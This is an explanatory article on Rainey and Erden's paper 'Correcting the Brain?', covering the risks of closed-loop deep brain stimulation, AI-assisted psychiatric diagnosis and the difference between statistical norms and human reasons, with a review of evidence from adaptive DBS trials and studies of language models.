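# Yasemin J. Erden on the ethics of neuroscience, neurotechnology and AI

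## Erden, Rainey and the Human Brain Project

Yasemin J. Erden is a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands who writes about minds, brains and psychiatry, and about technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). She and Stephen Rainey, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the paper *Correcting the Brain?* (Rainey and Erden, 2020) about what could happen to psychiatry as it adopts brain recordings and the software that interprets them. They warned that doctors might slide from knowing what brains usually do to assuming what a brain ought to do, and then treat any departure from the usual pattern as proof of illness. They expected the technology to help with assessment and research, and they wanted psychiatrists to keep discussing and questioning its results.

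The paper's subtitle names four fields (neuroscience, neurotechnology, psychiatry and AI), and the argument needs all of them. For example, a clinic might use a neurotechnology device to record the brain activity of a patient with persistent low mood. AI software trained on many other people's recordings flags hers as unusual, and published neuroscience research links such patterns to mood. A psychiatrist must then decide whether she has a disorder, and whether telling her so would do her any good. The software only compares her recording with a sample of others, so calling her disordered takes a further judgement about her as a person. An engineer who checked the device, or a statistician who checked the software, might find nothing wrong, because the mistake of treating "unusual" as "disordered" happens between the fields.

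In 2020 Erden was a senior lecturer in philosophy at St Mary's University, Twickenham, and Rainey was a research fellow at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Erden is now an associate professor at the University of Twente, and Rainey later moved to Delft University of Technology. Erden sits on the committee of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour and on the council of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, according to her profile at 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of four Dutch universities. She and Rainey have kept writing together, and Twente lists their papers on autism assessment and powered exoskeletons.

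### The link to the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project (HBP), the European Union's brain research programme, ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and combined neuroscience, computing and a funded ethics programme. Its goals included understanding the human brain more fully, improving the diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders, and developing new brain-like technologies. Much of the effort went into shared tools. *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, 2018), which Rainey co-wrote, describes the aim as a digital research infrastructure for brain science, cognitive neuroscience and brain-inspired computing, meaning hardware or software whose design borrows from the structure or working of brains.

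The Human Brain Project spent about 5% of its budget on the social sciences and humanities, according to the list of publications that its ethics researchers issued as the programme closed (Human Brain Project, 2023). Philosophers, sociologists and specialists in public engagement worked alongside the scientists from the beginning, which the list's editors, Kathinka Evers and Lise Bitsch, call unique among the large international brain initiatives. The ethics researchers also wrote joint position documents called Opinions, each meant to lead to an action plan.

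Rainey co-wrote two of these. The first, in 2017, was on data protection and privacy. Brain research on the HBP's scale means collecting and storing many kinds of data over long periods, and Rainey and six co-authors argued that the project had to go beyond what the law required, for instance by building privacy into its systems at the design stage. The second, in 2018, was on "dual use", the possibility that research intended for the clinic could also serve political, security, intelligence or military purposes. It classed research as "of concern" if it could threaten citizens' safety or well-being, or if researchers carried it out without responsible regard to such uses. A third Opinion, on trust and transparency in AI, followed, but Rainey did not co-write it. None of the three is about psychiatric diagnosis, though the second starts from a premise that the 2020 paper shares, that brain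 science increasingly allows people to assess and affect the thoughts and emotions of others.

No available record gives Erden a formal role in the HBP. Neither her name nor *Correcting the Brain?* appears in the project's publication list, although the list includes two other papers from the same journal issue. The list has gaps (it also omits the 2018 paper by Aicardi and colleagues, which came from the HBP's ethics subproject), so absence from it is good evidence but not proof. The paper's funding note supports the same conclusion. In the accepted manuscript, which St Mary's University put online in January 2020, Rainey and Erden acknowledge only a grant to Rainey from a project called BrainCom. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme funded both BrainCom and the HBP, but under separate grants.

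The paper is therefore connected with the HBP through Rainey's earlier work, the works it cites and the place where it appeared. Rainey and Erden cite two works on the HBP's list by the sociologist Nikolas Rose, one of them written with Joelle Abi-Rached. Rose also co-authored both of Rainey's Opinions. Rainey and Erden take the phrase "screen and intervene" from Rose and Abi-Rached, for a psychiatry in which detecting odd brain activity with a device is reason enough to treat it.

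The paper belongs to a collection in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* that grew out of a workshop in Chicago, which the Illinois Institute of Technology's centre for professional ethics held on 10 and 11 May 2018. According to Illinois Tech's *Call for Abstracts*, the organisers wanted to compare how neuroscientists and computer scientists approach intelligence, and to consider how brains and AI combine in neurotechnology. The three invited speakers listed on Illinois Tech's *Brain-Based and Artificial Intelligence* page were a computer scientist, a philosopher of technology and a neuroengineer.

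It is unclear whether Rainey or Erden attended the Chicago workshop, since the collection was also open to people who had not spoken there. The editors put out an open call for papers after the event, with abstracts due by 15 September 2018 (ISPR, *Brain-Based and Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In the collection's editorial, *Shaping Ethical Futures in Brain-Based and Artificial Intelligence Research*, Hildt, Laas and Sziron (2020) confirm that it mixes workshop talks with later submissions and that contributors were not asked to take a particular view. They group *Correcting the Brain?* with papers about concepts, because they think words such as "autonomy" and "intelligence" can mislead when writers carry them over from humans to machines, and that the risk grows when a machine is connected directly to a brain. HBP researchers wrote two other papers in the collection. Christine Aicardi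 and ten co-authors surveyed the ethics of the project's neurorobotics, which joins neuroscience with robotics, and Michele Farisco, Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles proposed a method for analysing cases in which AI replaces human workers.

### Brain devices, machine learning and the psychiatric interview

Neurotechnology means devices that record, interpret or alter activity in the brain or nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main distinction is between technologies that monitor brain processes and those that intervene in them. A neurofeedback device, for example, gives its user information about their own brain activity. Rainey and Erden call this an open-loop device because it records and processes brain signals without changing them.

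Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is the best-known way of intervening in the brain. A surgeon implants electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to a chosen region. Doctors use it to treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease, where the effect can be immediate. "You turn on the current and the trembling stops", Rainey told the journalist Rianne Lindhout. In *When tinkering with our brain, we'd be better off having a philosopher*, Lindhout (2024) adds that Dutch health insurance now also covers DBS for severe anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression, but only when therapy and medication have failed. Rainey and Erden saw little to worry about with regard to AI when DBS is used for Parkinson's, because patients can often adjust the strength and duration of the stimulation or switch it off.

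Anyone in the room can see whether a tremor has stopped, but in psychiatric uses, judging whether a depression has lifted depends heavily on what the patient reports, so the doctor who sets the current still needs to talk with the patient. A closed-loop device could weaken that dependence. It measures brain activity and automatically adjusts its own stimulation to keep the activity near a target. Software makes these adjustments because no person could make such fine corrections moment by moment. Most of Rainey and Erden's worries about control concern devices of this kind.

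Machine learning is used both in such devices and as a tool for analysis. In a typical diagnostic application, researchers gather brain recordings from many people and label each one, for example by whether the person has schizophrenia or no diagnosis. A program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test it on new recordings, and if it does well, they can apply it to a new patient. The program may pick out combinations of signals that no human would have noticed. Even the people who built it may be unable to explain how it reached its answer, which is why critics call such systems black boxes.

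At present, a clinician using ordinary diagnostic methods usually decides which of the original recordings came from people with a disorder. A program trained on these labels learns to reproduce psychiatrists' existing judgements from a different kind of evidence. Rainey and Erden touch on this difficulty when they report that machine learning might do better if medicine classified disorders by biomarkers rather than symptoms, which leave room for interpretation. Biomarkers are objective biological signs, such as blood sugar for diabetes. Rainey and Erden then ask whether the technology's "operating better" would mean that psychiatry was operating better.

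Psychiatrists ordinarily diagnose mostly by asking patients about their mood, sleep, beliefs and the course of their troubles, and by watching how they speak and behave. The psychiatrist compares this with the patterns of symptoms that the profession recognises as disorders, proposes a treatment, and sees the patient again to find out whether it worked. Rainey and Erden describe a cycle of observation and discussion, followed by reporting, intervention and treatment, which doctor and patient can repeat until the outcome is satisfactory. They mention the imbalance of power between doctor and patient several times, and claim only that the exchange still gives patients the means to reveal what they feel. The exchange also lets either side correct a mistake, since a patient can object to a question or come back and say that the pills made things worse.

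### Psychiatry as clinical neuroscience

Many psychiatrists find this method badly out of date. Rainey and Erden had in mind a particular statement of that view, *Psychiatry as a Clinical Neuroscience Discipline*, a 2005 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* by Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, and the Canadian neuroscientist Remi Quirion. Rainey and Erden cite it for the idea of psychiatry as "clinically applied neuroscience". Insel and Quirion's wording is slightly different. They suggest that psychiatrists and neurologists "may be best considered clinical neuroscientists".

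They began by saying that mental disorders had become one of the largest sources of medical disability in the world. Genetics and neuroscience had changed beyond recognition in twenty years, while psychiatric diagnosis and treatment had hardly changed. The available treatments were slow and incomplete, and aimed at symptoms. To do better, they argued, doctors would have to understand and treat mental disorders as brain disorders.

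Insel and Quirion thought this possible partly for historical reasons. Medicine had long defined mental disorders by the absence of an organic lesion, meaning visible physical damage. Once somebody found a lesion, the condition passed to neurology. They thought functional brain imaging undermined that division, because it could reveal abnormal activity in a circuit with no structural damage. In their view, the boundary between organic disorders and functional ones (those without a known physical lesion) mostly reflected what older instruments could not detect. Rainey and Erden disagree, describing the boundary as "hitherto essential to discourse on mental illness" and counting its blurring as a risk.

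Insel and Quirion's leading example was depression. Several imaging studies had found that patients who recovered, unlike those who did not, showed reduced activity in Area 25, a small region at the front of the brain. The pattern held whether patients had taken antidepressants, undergone cognitive behaviour therapy or improved on a placebo. Insel and Quirion thought that studies of this circuit might soon predict who would respond to treatment, as imaging already did elsewhere in medicine. For diagnosis, they imagined a scan that would show how a patient's brain reacted to stimulation, much as a cardiac stress test images the heart under exertion to find coronary disease. But an association across groups of patients is far from a test that works for one patient, and they conceded that no study of brain receptors had yet produced a diagnostic test for a major mental disorder.

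They expected scores of genes to contribute to a condition such as schizophrenia, and doubted that genetics would produce a yes-or-no test for most disorders. They also gave experience a large role, rather than reducing everything to genes and chemistry, and used an experiment on rats to show how experience could affect the brain. Pups whose mothers licked and groomed them most became adults that reacted less to stress. The proposed explanation involved methylation, a chemical tagging that silences genes. Grooming was thought to reduce methylation at one gene, without changing the genetic sequence, so that the brain made more of a receptor that helps curb the stress response.

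Insel and Quirion hoped that doctors would diagnose from biomarkers and choose treatments to fit the individual, as cancer specialists had begun to do. Doctors might also detect illness early enough to prevent a first psychotic episode in an adolescent at high risk. Bringing psychiatry back into the rest of medicine would, they hoped, lessen stigma and improve care for patients who also had heart disease or diabetes. They insisted that none of this meant "designing exotic technologies for a few privileged patients". They also wanted to keep much of the older psychiatry, including psychological treatments and an understanding of human relationships. They saw the challenge as how to "incorporate neuroscience without losing the discipline's sophisticated understanding of behavior and emotion".

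Some of their forecasts were premature. They thought it likely that imaging would allow a "quantitative approach to biodiagnosis" within the coming decade. Psychiatric News reported that in 2010 Insel was still looking ten years ahead, to a time when "clinical neuroscience" might be the better name for psychiatry. Four years later, in a lecture titled "From Psychiatry to Clinical Neuroscience", he told American psychiatrists that their field had failed to "bend the curve" in the prevalence and cost of mental illness. Psychiatric News' *Insel Outlines the Psychiatry of the Future Treating Disorders of Neural Circuitry* (2014) records this as one of four "inconvenient truths", which he offered as reasons for continuing. Rainey and Erden were also writing about a possible future psychiatry, and they grant that the reductive practice they fear "is not how psychiatry works now".

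The ambition persists despite the missed dates. In *Integration of neuroscience into psychiatric training and practice*, Mark, Poole and Agrawal (2025) want every psychiatrist in Britain to have continuing training in neuroscience, as part of a model that also includes psychological and social causes. Belin and Husain, who edit two leading neurology journals, go further in *The return of neuropsychiatry* (2026). They call for neurology and psychiatry to reunite, partly because Parkinson's disease, once a textbook neurological condition, has turned out to involve many psychiatric symptoms too.

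Insel and Quirion are therefore closer to Rainey and Erden on the value of talking to patients than the phrase "brain disorders" suggests. But they do not discuss what a psychiatrist should do when a scan conflicts with a patient's own account, and much of Rainey and Erden's warning depends on that case.

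## The 2020 warning about correcting brains

Rainey and Erden describe two ways in which psychiatry might correct brains. A device could hold a patient's brain activity at a target that somebody chose in advance. Or a psychiatrist could diagnose a fault because the patient's brain activity differs from the usual pattern, and then treat her to make it match. Either way, somebody has to decide what the brain ought to be doing, and Rainey and Erden worry that the technology will make that decision look like a measurement.

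### How a closed-loop device works

Rainey and Erden compare an open-loop device to a spectator. But engineers also tend to call ordinary DBS for Parkinson's disease "open-loop", because the stimulation does not respond to the brain. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. Ordinary DBS acts on the brain, though the patient often keeps some control over it.

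A closed-loop device records and stimulates in a repeating cycle:

1. Electrodes record electrical activity in a chosen part of the brain.
2. Software decodes the recording by picking out a feature that tends to accompany the symptom.
3. The software compares this feature with a target that a clinician set earlier.
4. If the feature is off target, the device raises or lowers the stimulation.
5. The electrodes record the result, and the cycle begins again.

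Rainey and Erden point out that such a device could take over the observing and treating that doctor and patient otherwise do together. Once a clinician has calibrated the device, it can run without anyone asking the patient how she feels.

Suppose a woman called Marta receives an implant for recurrent depression. On the first day her psychiatrist records her brain activity while she feels calm, and they agree to use that pattern as the target. The implant works well. Eight months later her brother dies. Her brain activity moves away from the target, so the software raises the stimulation, and she feels almost nothing at the funeral. Marta decides that she would rather grieve, and that "calm" was too simple a goal. But she can't adjust the implant at home, and her next appointment is six weeks away, by which time the stimulation may have calmed her so much that she no longer wants to change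 it.

### The argument about agency and responsibility

Marta's implant can only help if steadying her brain activity also steadies her mood. Rainey and Erden think such a device assumes a one-to-one relation between neural processes and the desired mental state. They doubt this, partly because mental activity can also change brain activity, as when someone thinks through a problem. Mental states are also part of a person's social, cultural and bodily life, which software may struggle to encode. Marta's recording after the funeral might resemble the start of a relapse when she is in fact grieving.

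This objection sets too high a standard for the designers. A doctor can prescribe an antidepressant without believing that each level of a brain chemical corresponds to exactly one mood, and an implant likewise needs only a link that is reliable enough to be useful. Researchers would have to test how reliable the link is for mood.

Rainey and Erden next argue that a closed-loop device may leave its user unable to act on a change of mind. A driver who regrets setting out, or who runs into bad weather, can turn the car round. But the device's software reinforces the target set at the original calibration from moment to moment, so the user's first decision can be "sealed off from revision".

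Marta is stuck because she cannot reach the controls, and because the stimulation may also be affecting the judgement she would use to decide whether to use them. An engineer could solve the first problem by giving her a switch. The second is harder, because she might no longer want to press it.

Even so, a closed loop does not always reduce a person's agency. Ordinary DBS also keeps applying a past decision, since the current stays at its setting until somebody changes it. Severe depression can make people less able to act on reasons, so a working implant might restore more control than it removes. Some patients, knowing what their relapses are like, might want a device they could not easily switch off during one. We should therefore compare Marta's situation with the implant to her situation without it, which Rainey and Erden say little about.

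Rainey and Erden also expect responsibility to become harder to assign. Suppose Marta, while the implant is keeping her calm, signs away her share of her brother's house without hesitating. She may have had her own reasons, or the stimulation may have removed the reluctance that would have stopped her. They call this a "hybrid" form of control, in which the rationale for an action might lie with the person or with the software. Marta's responsibility is harder still to judge because she chose the implant, and so helped make herself less responsive to reasons. They do not propose a rule for dividing the responsibility.

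A closed-loop device might also affect what a person seems to see, as well as how she reasons about it. Rainey and Erden cite experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses from outside the head, as showing that different neural states can support different perceptual judgements. Those experiments are far removed from a therapeutic implant, and Rainey and Erden conclude only that psychiatrists should take great care with closed-loop devices.

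### Trials of adaptive stimulation

Closed-loop DBS is now a commercial treatment for Parkinson's disease, called adaptive DBS. The device maker Medtronic began selling it in Japan in May 2020, two months before *Correcting the Brain?* appeared in the journal, and in Europe in January 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 20 February 2025. Rainey and Erden had used DBS for Parkinson's as a reassuring contrast because a human was in control, so the new version partly tests their argument.

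The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes how the Medtronic system works. Electrodes pick up the combined electrical rhythms of nearby nerve cells, and the software measures the strength of rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second. Strong rhythms in much of this range tend to accompany slowness and stiffness. In the "dual threshold" mode, the current rises when the signal is above an upper threshold, falls when it is below a lower one, and otherwise stays the same. The "single threshold" mode uses only one threshold. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) report in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* that the current can move between its limits in a quarter of a second in this mode, whereas the dual mode takes minutes.

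A patient could follow this rule without any training in computing, so the device is not the kind of black box that Rainey and Erden feared. That could change if future devices use machine learning, which Koeglsperger and colleagues think may help to combine several signals. They ask for algorithms that people can interpret.

Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) describe Medtronic's main trial, ADAPT-PD, in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. It had 68 participants in the United States, Canada and Europe, all already stable on continuous DBS. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes, single and dual, spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one used that one. Participants kept diaries of their good hours, when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary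 movements. Adaptive DBS counted as successful for a participant if they had at most two fewer good hours a day than on continuous DBS. By that standard, the dual mode succeeded for 91% of the 40 people who tried it, and the single mode for 79% of 35.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The two-hour margin replaced the original one after the FDA found a statistical flaw, so the agency treated the results as descriptive. Participants also knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive DBS, which could have raised their expectations. A third of the 68 never reached the evaluation, some because they lacked a usable brain signal or could not tolerate the adaptive modes, and others for practical reasons such as travel. The dual mode added 1.3 good hours a day on average, but Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 people who did better on it and 13 who did worse. The FDA concluded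 that adaptive DBS could benefit some carefully selected patients, but that the trial could not show whether it worked better than continuous DBS.

The trial is more informative about control. Patients can pause the adaptive mode with a handheld programmer, which returns the stimulation to a fixed level set by the clinician rather than switching the device off. They can also adjust some settings within the clinician's limits. Clinicians choose the brain signal, the thresholds and the highest and lowest permitted current, and they can return a patient to continuous DBS altogether. They set the lowest current high enough to control the patient's symptoms, because in at least one earlier study symptoms had sometimes come back when the current fell to zero.

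Patients and clinicians needed these controls. While clinicians were setting up and adjusting the adaptive modes, 39 of 70 patients had at least one adverse effect from the stimulation. The FDA's safety figures include a second, smaller group of participants. Over the whole trial, reprogramming the device, switching modes or pausing resolved most such problems. The FDA also rules out DBS for anyone who cannot operate the patient controller and has nobody to help. Rainey and Erden had written that technological solutions to human problems are best when they are reversible. The approved system does fairly well by that standard, which shows that a closed-loop device can be designed to let people change their minds.

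The patients' preferences support a different part of the paper. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of participants preferred adaptive DBS even though their diaries showed fewer good hours than on continuous DBS. They suggest these patients may have valued something the diaries didn't record, such as steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. If the clinicians had relied only on the diaries, they might have returned many of these patients to the treatment they liked less.

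Evidence for adaptive DBS is still growing. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, followed eight patients through two weeks of continuous and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. Overall well-being improved on the adaptive setting and six chose to keep it, though all eight knew which setting they were on. In June 2026 two groups published studies of stimulation that adapts to walking. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* was a randomised feasibility trial in which the current never fell below half of the patient's usual therapeutic level. In the other study, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) reported that adaptive stimulation improved gait. The Italian company Newronika (2026) received European certification for the latest version of its own adaptive system in July, and in September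 it announced the first implant in ADVENT, an international trial that compares adaptive with conventional DBS.

None of this work tests a mood implant like Marta's. In April 2026, Parkinson's was still the only use of adaptive DBS with FDA approval, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that the brain signal guiding these devices has only a limited and inconsistent relationship with mood. Even for movement, the signal accounts for roughly 17 to 20% of the differences in severity between patients, though it may track changes within one patient more closely. These figures support Rainey and Erden's doubts about a one-to-one relation. Someone whose tremor returns can notice it and press pause, but a mood implant might dull the dissatisfaction that would prompt its user to do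 so, and a trial in Parkinson's disease cannot show how often that would happen.

### Personality and the self

Rainey and Erden add that a loss of responsiveness to reasons "could even amount to a kind of personality change". They make this cautious claim in one sentence and cite earlier work, including *I miss being me* (2017), Gilbert and colleagues' study of patients' experiences.

DBS can affect mood and behaviour. The FDA lists depression, apathy, irritability, euphoria and disinhibition among the possible effects, and warns that they may be temporary or permanent. The dispute is over whether such effects amount to a change of personality. A few days of euphoria that end when a clinician lowers the current look more like a side effect. A lasting change in what someone cares about would be more plausible as a personality change, but the disease itself or a change in medication might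 also explain it. Relief from a long illness can also make people seem different to their families, and the patient may regard the change as a recovery.

ADAPT-PD does little to settle the matter. The most common adverse effects of stimulation were problems with movement, which is mildly reassuring. But the trial excluded people with high depression scores, and although participants reported on their emotional well-being, the FDA's list of the trial's assessments includes no personality test.

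A different criticism is that such worries equate the self with the brain. Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017) made this criticism in *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*. They were responding to a paper by Goering and colleagues on closed-loop DBS for psychiatry, which Rainey and Erden cite. Goering and colleagues had concluded that closed-loop devices outside the brain raise no significant problems for identity and agency. Racine and colleagues argued that the artificial pancreas, which monitors blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically, does raise such problems, and that anyone who considers relationships part of the self should expect this.

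The charge fits Rainey and Erden less well, since they warn against reducing persons to "neurochemical selves" and insist that mental life has a social setting. But their case against closed-loop devices contains a related tension. They object that the devices rely on the assumption that a neural state fixes a mental state, yet they also fear that a device which holds the neural state steady will trap the user's mind. If neural states only loosely determine mental states, such a device should have only limited control over the mind. Their best reply is that stimulation can influence someone's judgement without determining it, and that even a modest influence matters if the person cannot detect it or stop it. The degree of danger would then vary with the device and the patient.

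### Correction by diagnosis

A brain can also become something to correct before anyone implants a device. In the "screen and intervene" approach, unusual activity is reason enough to treat. The treatment might be a drug or what Rainey and Erden call "writing to brains", which means using electromagnetic fields to excite or inhibit neural activity. The approach doesn't first establish whether the unusual activity causes a patient's distress, results from it or has nothing to do with it, and the recording alone may not show which.

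The problem gets worse when the finding comes from a black box. If software flags the recording of a patient with low mood and she asks her psychiatrist why, the psychiatrist can tell her how often the program has been right about other people, but not what it found in her case. Rainey and Erden borrow Bjørn Hofmann's term "technological paternalism" for misplaced faith in the objectivity of a device's results. Medicine has become less willing to let doctors decide what is good for patients without consulting them. Rainey and Erden fear that this paternalism could return through machines, which patients cannot argue with as they could with a doctor.

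They also claim that even a correct diagnosis would have "limited legitimacy" if it depended on a process nobody could explain. The claim makes most sense if a diagnosis does more than label a condition correctly. It justifies treatment and can change how a patient sees herself, so she has a strong interest in hearing the reasons for it.

One objection is that doctors already prescribe drugs they only partly understand, because trials show that patients get better, so a well-tested diagnostic program might deserve similar trust. But drug trials can measure whether patients recover, while tests of the program may have shown only that it agrees with psychiatrists' own labels. Evidence that patients do better when their doctors use the program would be stronger. The worry about legitimacy is also much weaker if the program supplies one piece of evidence for doctor and patient to discuss, a use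 that Rainey and Erden accept.

Labels can mislead researchers as well. Rainey and Erden take an example from Joseph Dumit, who noticed that researchers called brain scans of patients diagnosed with schizophrenia "schizophrenia", and the other scans "normal controls". In Dumit's phrase, "the symptom has been collapsed into the referent". The patients already had their diagnosis, and the scans showed something about their brains. Calling the scans "schizophrenia" makes it easy to think that they show the illness, and then that anyone with a similar scan must have it.

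This shortcut would change how a psychiatrist interprets what a patient says. Rainey and Erden contrast a patient who shows symptoms of a mood disorder with one who has a neural abnormality that leads them to report disordered mood. The same person, saying the same things, could fit either description. What the patient says is the main evidence about the illness under the first description, but under the second it is a by-product of a brain fault, and the psychiatrist may see less reason to ask about it. Rainey and Erden do not document any cases of this.

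Rainey and Erden also say that people without Western European ancestry are seriously under-represented in the comparison data. A program might therefore flag someone's brain as unusual partly because few people like them took part in the research. Wider recruitment would help, but it would not justify treating the average as a goal. Researchers can combine thousands of recordings into a datafied brain, a model of how brains usually function, and use it to study brains in general. In Rainey and Erden's view, this model is not the "proper brain", however many recordings it includes, and a brain is not deviant just because it differs from the model. The difference may still be a useful clue, for instance when it accompanies distress.

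In *Datafied Brains and Digital Twins* (2022), which he wrote alone, Rainey connected these models with devices that stimulate the brain. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual version of a physical object, with data flowing in both directions. The twin of a bridge, for example, could receive readings from sensors and change the traffic signals when the load became too heavy. Rainey suggests that a stimulator which detects the start of a seizure and acts to prevent it might work in the same way. He warns that processing brain data can look like deduction when it rests on inductive inference, which can go wrong in a new case. In such a device, a mistake in the model would alter the patient's brain activity as well as her medical record.

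## Human reasons, AI and brain-inspired computing

Rainey and Erden's warnings about implants and diagnoses depend on the more general claim that people weigh reasons and statistical software does not. They call the human ability to reason and to act for reasons "human intelligence" (HI). For example, a father who leaves the room to sneeze so as not to wake the baby has a reason for leaving, whereas the sneeze itself only has a cause. They define AI very broadly, as any technological attempt to reproduce or simulate decision-making and reasoning.

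Their argument has four steps:

1. People act for reasons, and they judge whether those reasons are good.
2. AI learns statistically from past cases.
3. Learning of this kind yields only descriptive norms, which are standards of what is usual. It does not yield evaluative norms, which are standards of what is good, right or reasonable.
4. An AI analysis of someone's mental states will therefore miss some of the reasons on which that person acts.

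Rainey and Erden write only that AI "often" or "typically" works in this way, and they offer the conclusion as a suggestion.

### The gap between seeing a reason and acting on it

Rainey and Erden describe a "gap" between recognising a reason and acting on it, in which people ask whether the reason is good, appropriate or worthy. Marta, the woman with the implant for depression, could see that missing her brother's funeral would spare her a painful day, but she might well decide that this was a poor reason for a sister to stay away.

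Her decision depends on her thinking of herself as his sister. Rainey and Erden draw on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that reasons depend on a practical conception of oneself, connected with a wider world. Without such a conception, a person would lose any sense of having reasons to do one thing rather than another.

Their example is a lever on an unknown machine. "The handle fits my hand, so I will pull it" is a reason, but a weak one. Most people would leave the lever alone until they knew what it did. Someone who saw herself as a loose set of properties, in a world limited to the here and now, might pull it. An AI that learns from past cases, they write, is "as likely to pull the handle as not".

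That is probably wrong as a prediction about behaviour. People mostly leave unlabelled levers alone, so a system that had learned from their behaviour would mostly do the same. Rainey and Erden could reply that the system is cautious only because caution is common, and that it would readily pull the lever if its training data came from reckless people. That is a better argument, but people who grow up among reckless people often become reckless too.

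Psychiatrists need to understand reasons because their patients may act on strange ones. Rainey and Erden consider a patient with a delusion of persecution. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are listening through the wall. He keeps the radio on all day, whispers on the phone and won't let the landlord in. Nothing supports his belief, but his actions make sense to anyone who imagines holding it, and a nurse who does so can sometimes predict what he will do next.

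If his psychiatrist attributed all this to a brain fault, as Rainey and Erden fear, nobody would ask him about the neighbours. But both kinds of explanation can be true. A brain fault might explain how he came to believe in the listeners, while his reasons explain why he turned on the radio. A psychiatrist who knew only about the fault would have little idea how to persuade him to let the landlord in.

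The ability to act for reasons can also come and go. A relative of someone with Alzheimer's disease may know from months of experience that the patient is lucid most mornings and struggles later in the day, a pattern that a single brain recording could easily miss. Rainey and Erden want psychiatry to "presume agency". Doctors would start by expecting a patient to have reasons, then ask where and when the ability to act for reasons fails.

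Some psychologists would say that this picture gives people too much credit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the dispute over moral judgement. Rationalists think it comes from deliberate reasoning. Intuitionists think it is typically a quick emotional response, and dual-process theorists add that explicit reasons often follow immediately afterwards. If the intuitionists are right, people often decide first and find reasons later. Rainey and Erden can accept much of this, since their argument requires only that people can stop and assess their reasons.

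### Whether learning from cases yields only what is usual

The third step is the weakest. People also learn norms from cases. Hardly anyone tells a child exactly how far to stand from someone in conversation, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that there is no standard language for doing so. It treats this as an implicit norm, which a community maintains through patterns of approval and disapproval. Another example is a road where the legal limit is 65 miles per hour but other drivers expect 75. A newcomer can learn the expected speed from the traffic and the honking. If people can learn from cases what they should do, then learning from cases cannot be what prevents AI from doing the same.

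Brain recordings contain no advice, but ordinary text is full of praise, blame and argument, so a language model trained on it can learn what people think is good as well as what they do. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes an early attempt at this, a program called Delphi built from people's moral judgements. Its makers called their approach descriptive, meaning that they wanted to capture facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad" without asserting that abandoning babies is bad.

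Rainey and Erden could likewise say that any language model has learned what people usually value but cannot judge whether they are right to value it. This makes the third step more plausible but much less damaging. To understand the man with the radio, a psychiatrist needs to know what the man values and believes, and software that has learned a lot about what people value might help.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, argue that language models' answers combine what is usual with what is ideal. In an earlier version, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), they asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as daily hours of television, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, that first number was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

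That result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4's spontaneous figure for daily calories was 3.7, against an average of 2,400 and an ideal of 2,000, and the researchers counted this as a shift towards the ideal. The model gave small numbers for most subjects, and the ideal was below the average in most categories. In the six categories where the ideal was higher, the spontaneous number moved towards it only twice.

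In a more convincing second experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the hours that each of a hundred people spent on it, along with a grade for each. More glubbing earned better grades in some runs and worse grades in others. The model's spontaneous answers again shifted from the average towards the ideal, which it could have learned only from the prompt.

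If this holds more widely, it creates a problem that Rainey and Erden did not foresee. They feared that psychiatrists would mistake a statistical average for an ideal. But a psychiatrist who asks a language model how long people normally grieve might get an answer closer to how long people ought to grieve, and mistake it for the average.

Even a purely statistical standard requires someone to choose a statistic. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that the mean and the most common value can be far apart when a few cases are extreme. Two engineers with the same recordings could therefore disagree about what a usual brain is like.

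Software can also work to standards that don't depend on what is usual. Rainey and Erden mention programs that beat people at games with original moves. Such moves are good because they help to win, however rarely anyone has played them. By 2026 AI systems were producing long mathematical proofs that other software checked line by line, and a proof that passes is valid even if no mathematician has ever argued that way. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI systems that publish whatever is statistically likely from those that first apply an outside test, such as a check for correctness. In its analysis, a body of text that AI systems keep learning from and adding to becomes shallower without such tests, but can keep its deeper structure with them.

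Rainey and Erden allow that AI and people share some logical norms, but they add that logical consistency isn't always central to how people behave, and this limits what we can learn about psychiatry from the proofs. A program can check whether a proof is valid because mathematicians agree on the rules, but there is no comparable test for whether Marta should grieve without the implant's help. Her own view would have to be a large part of any answer.

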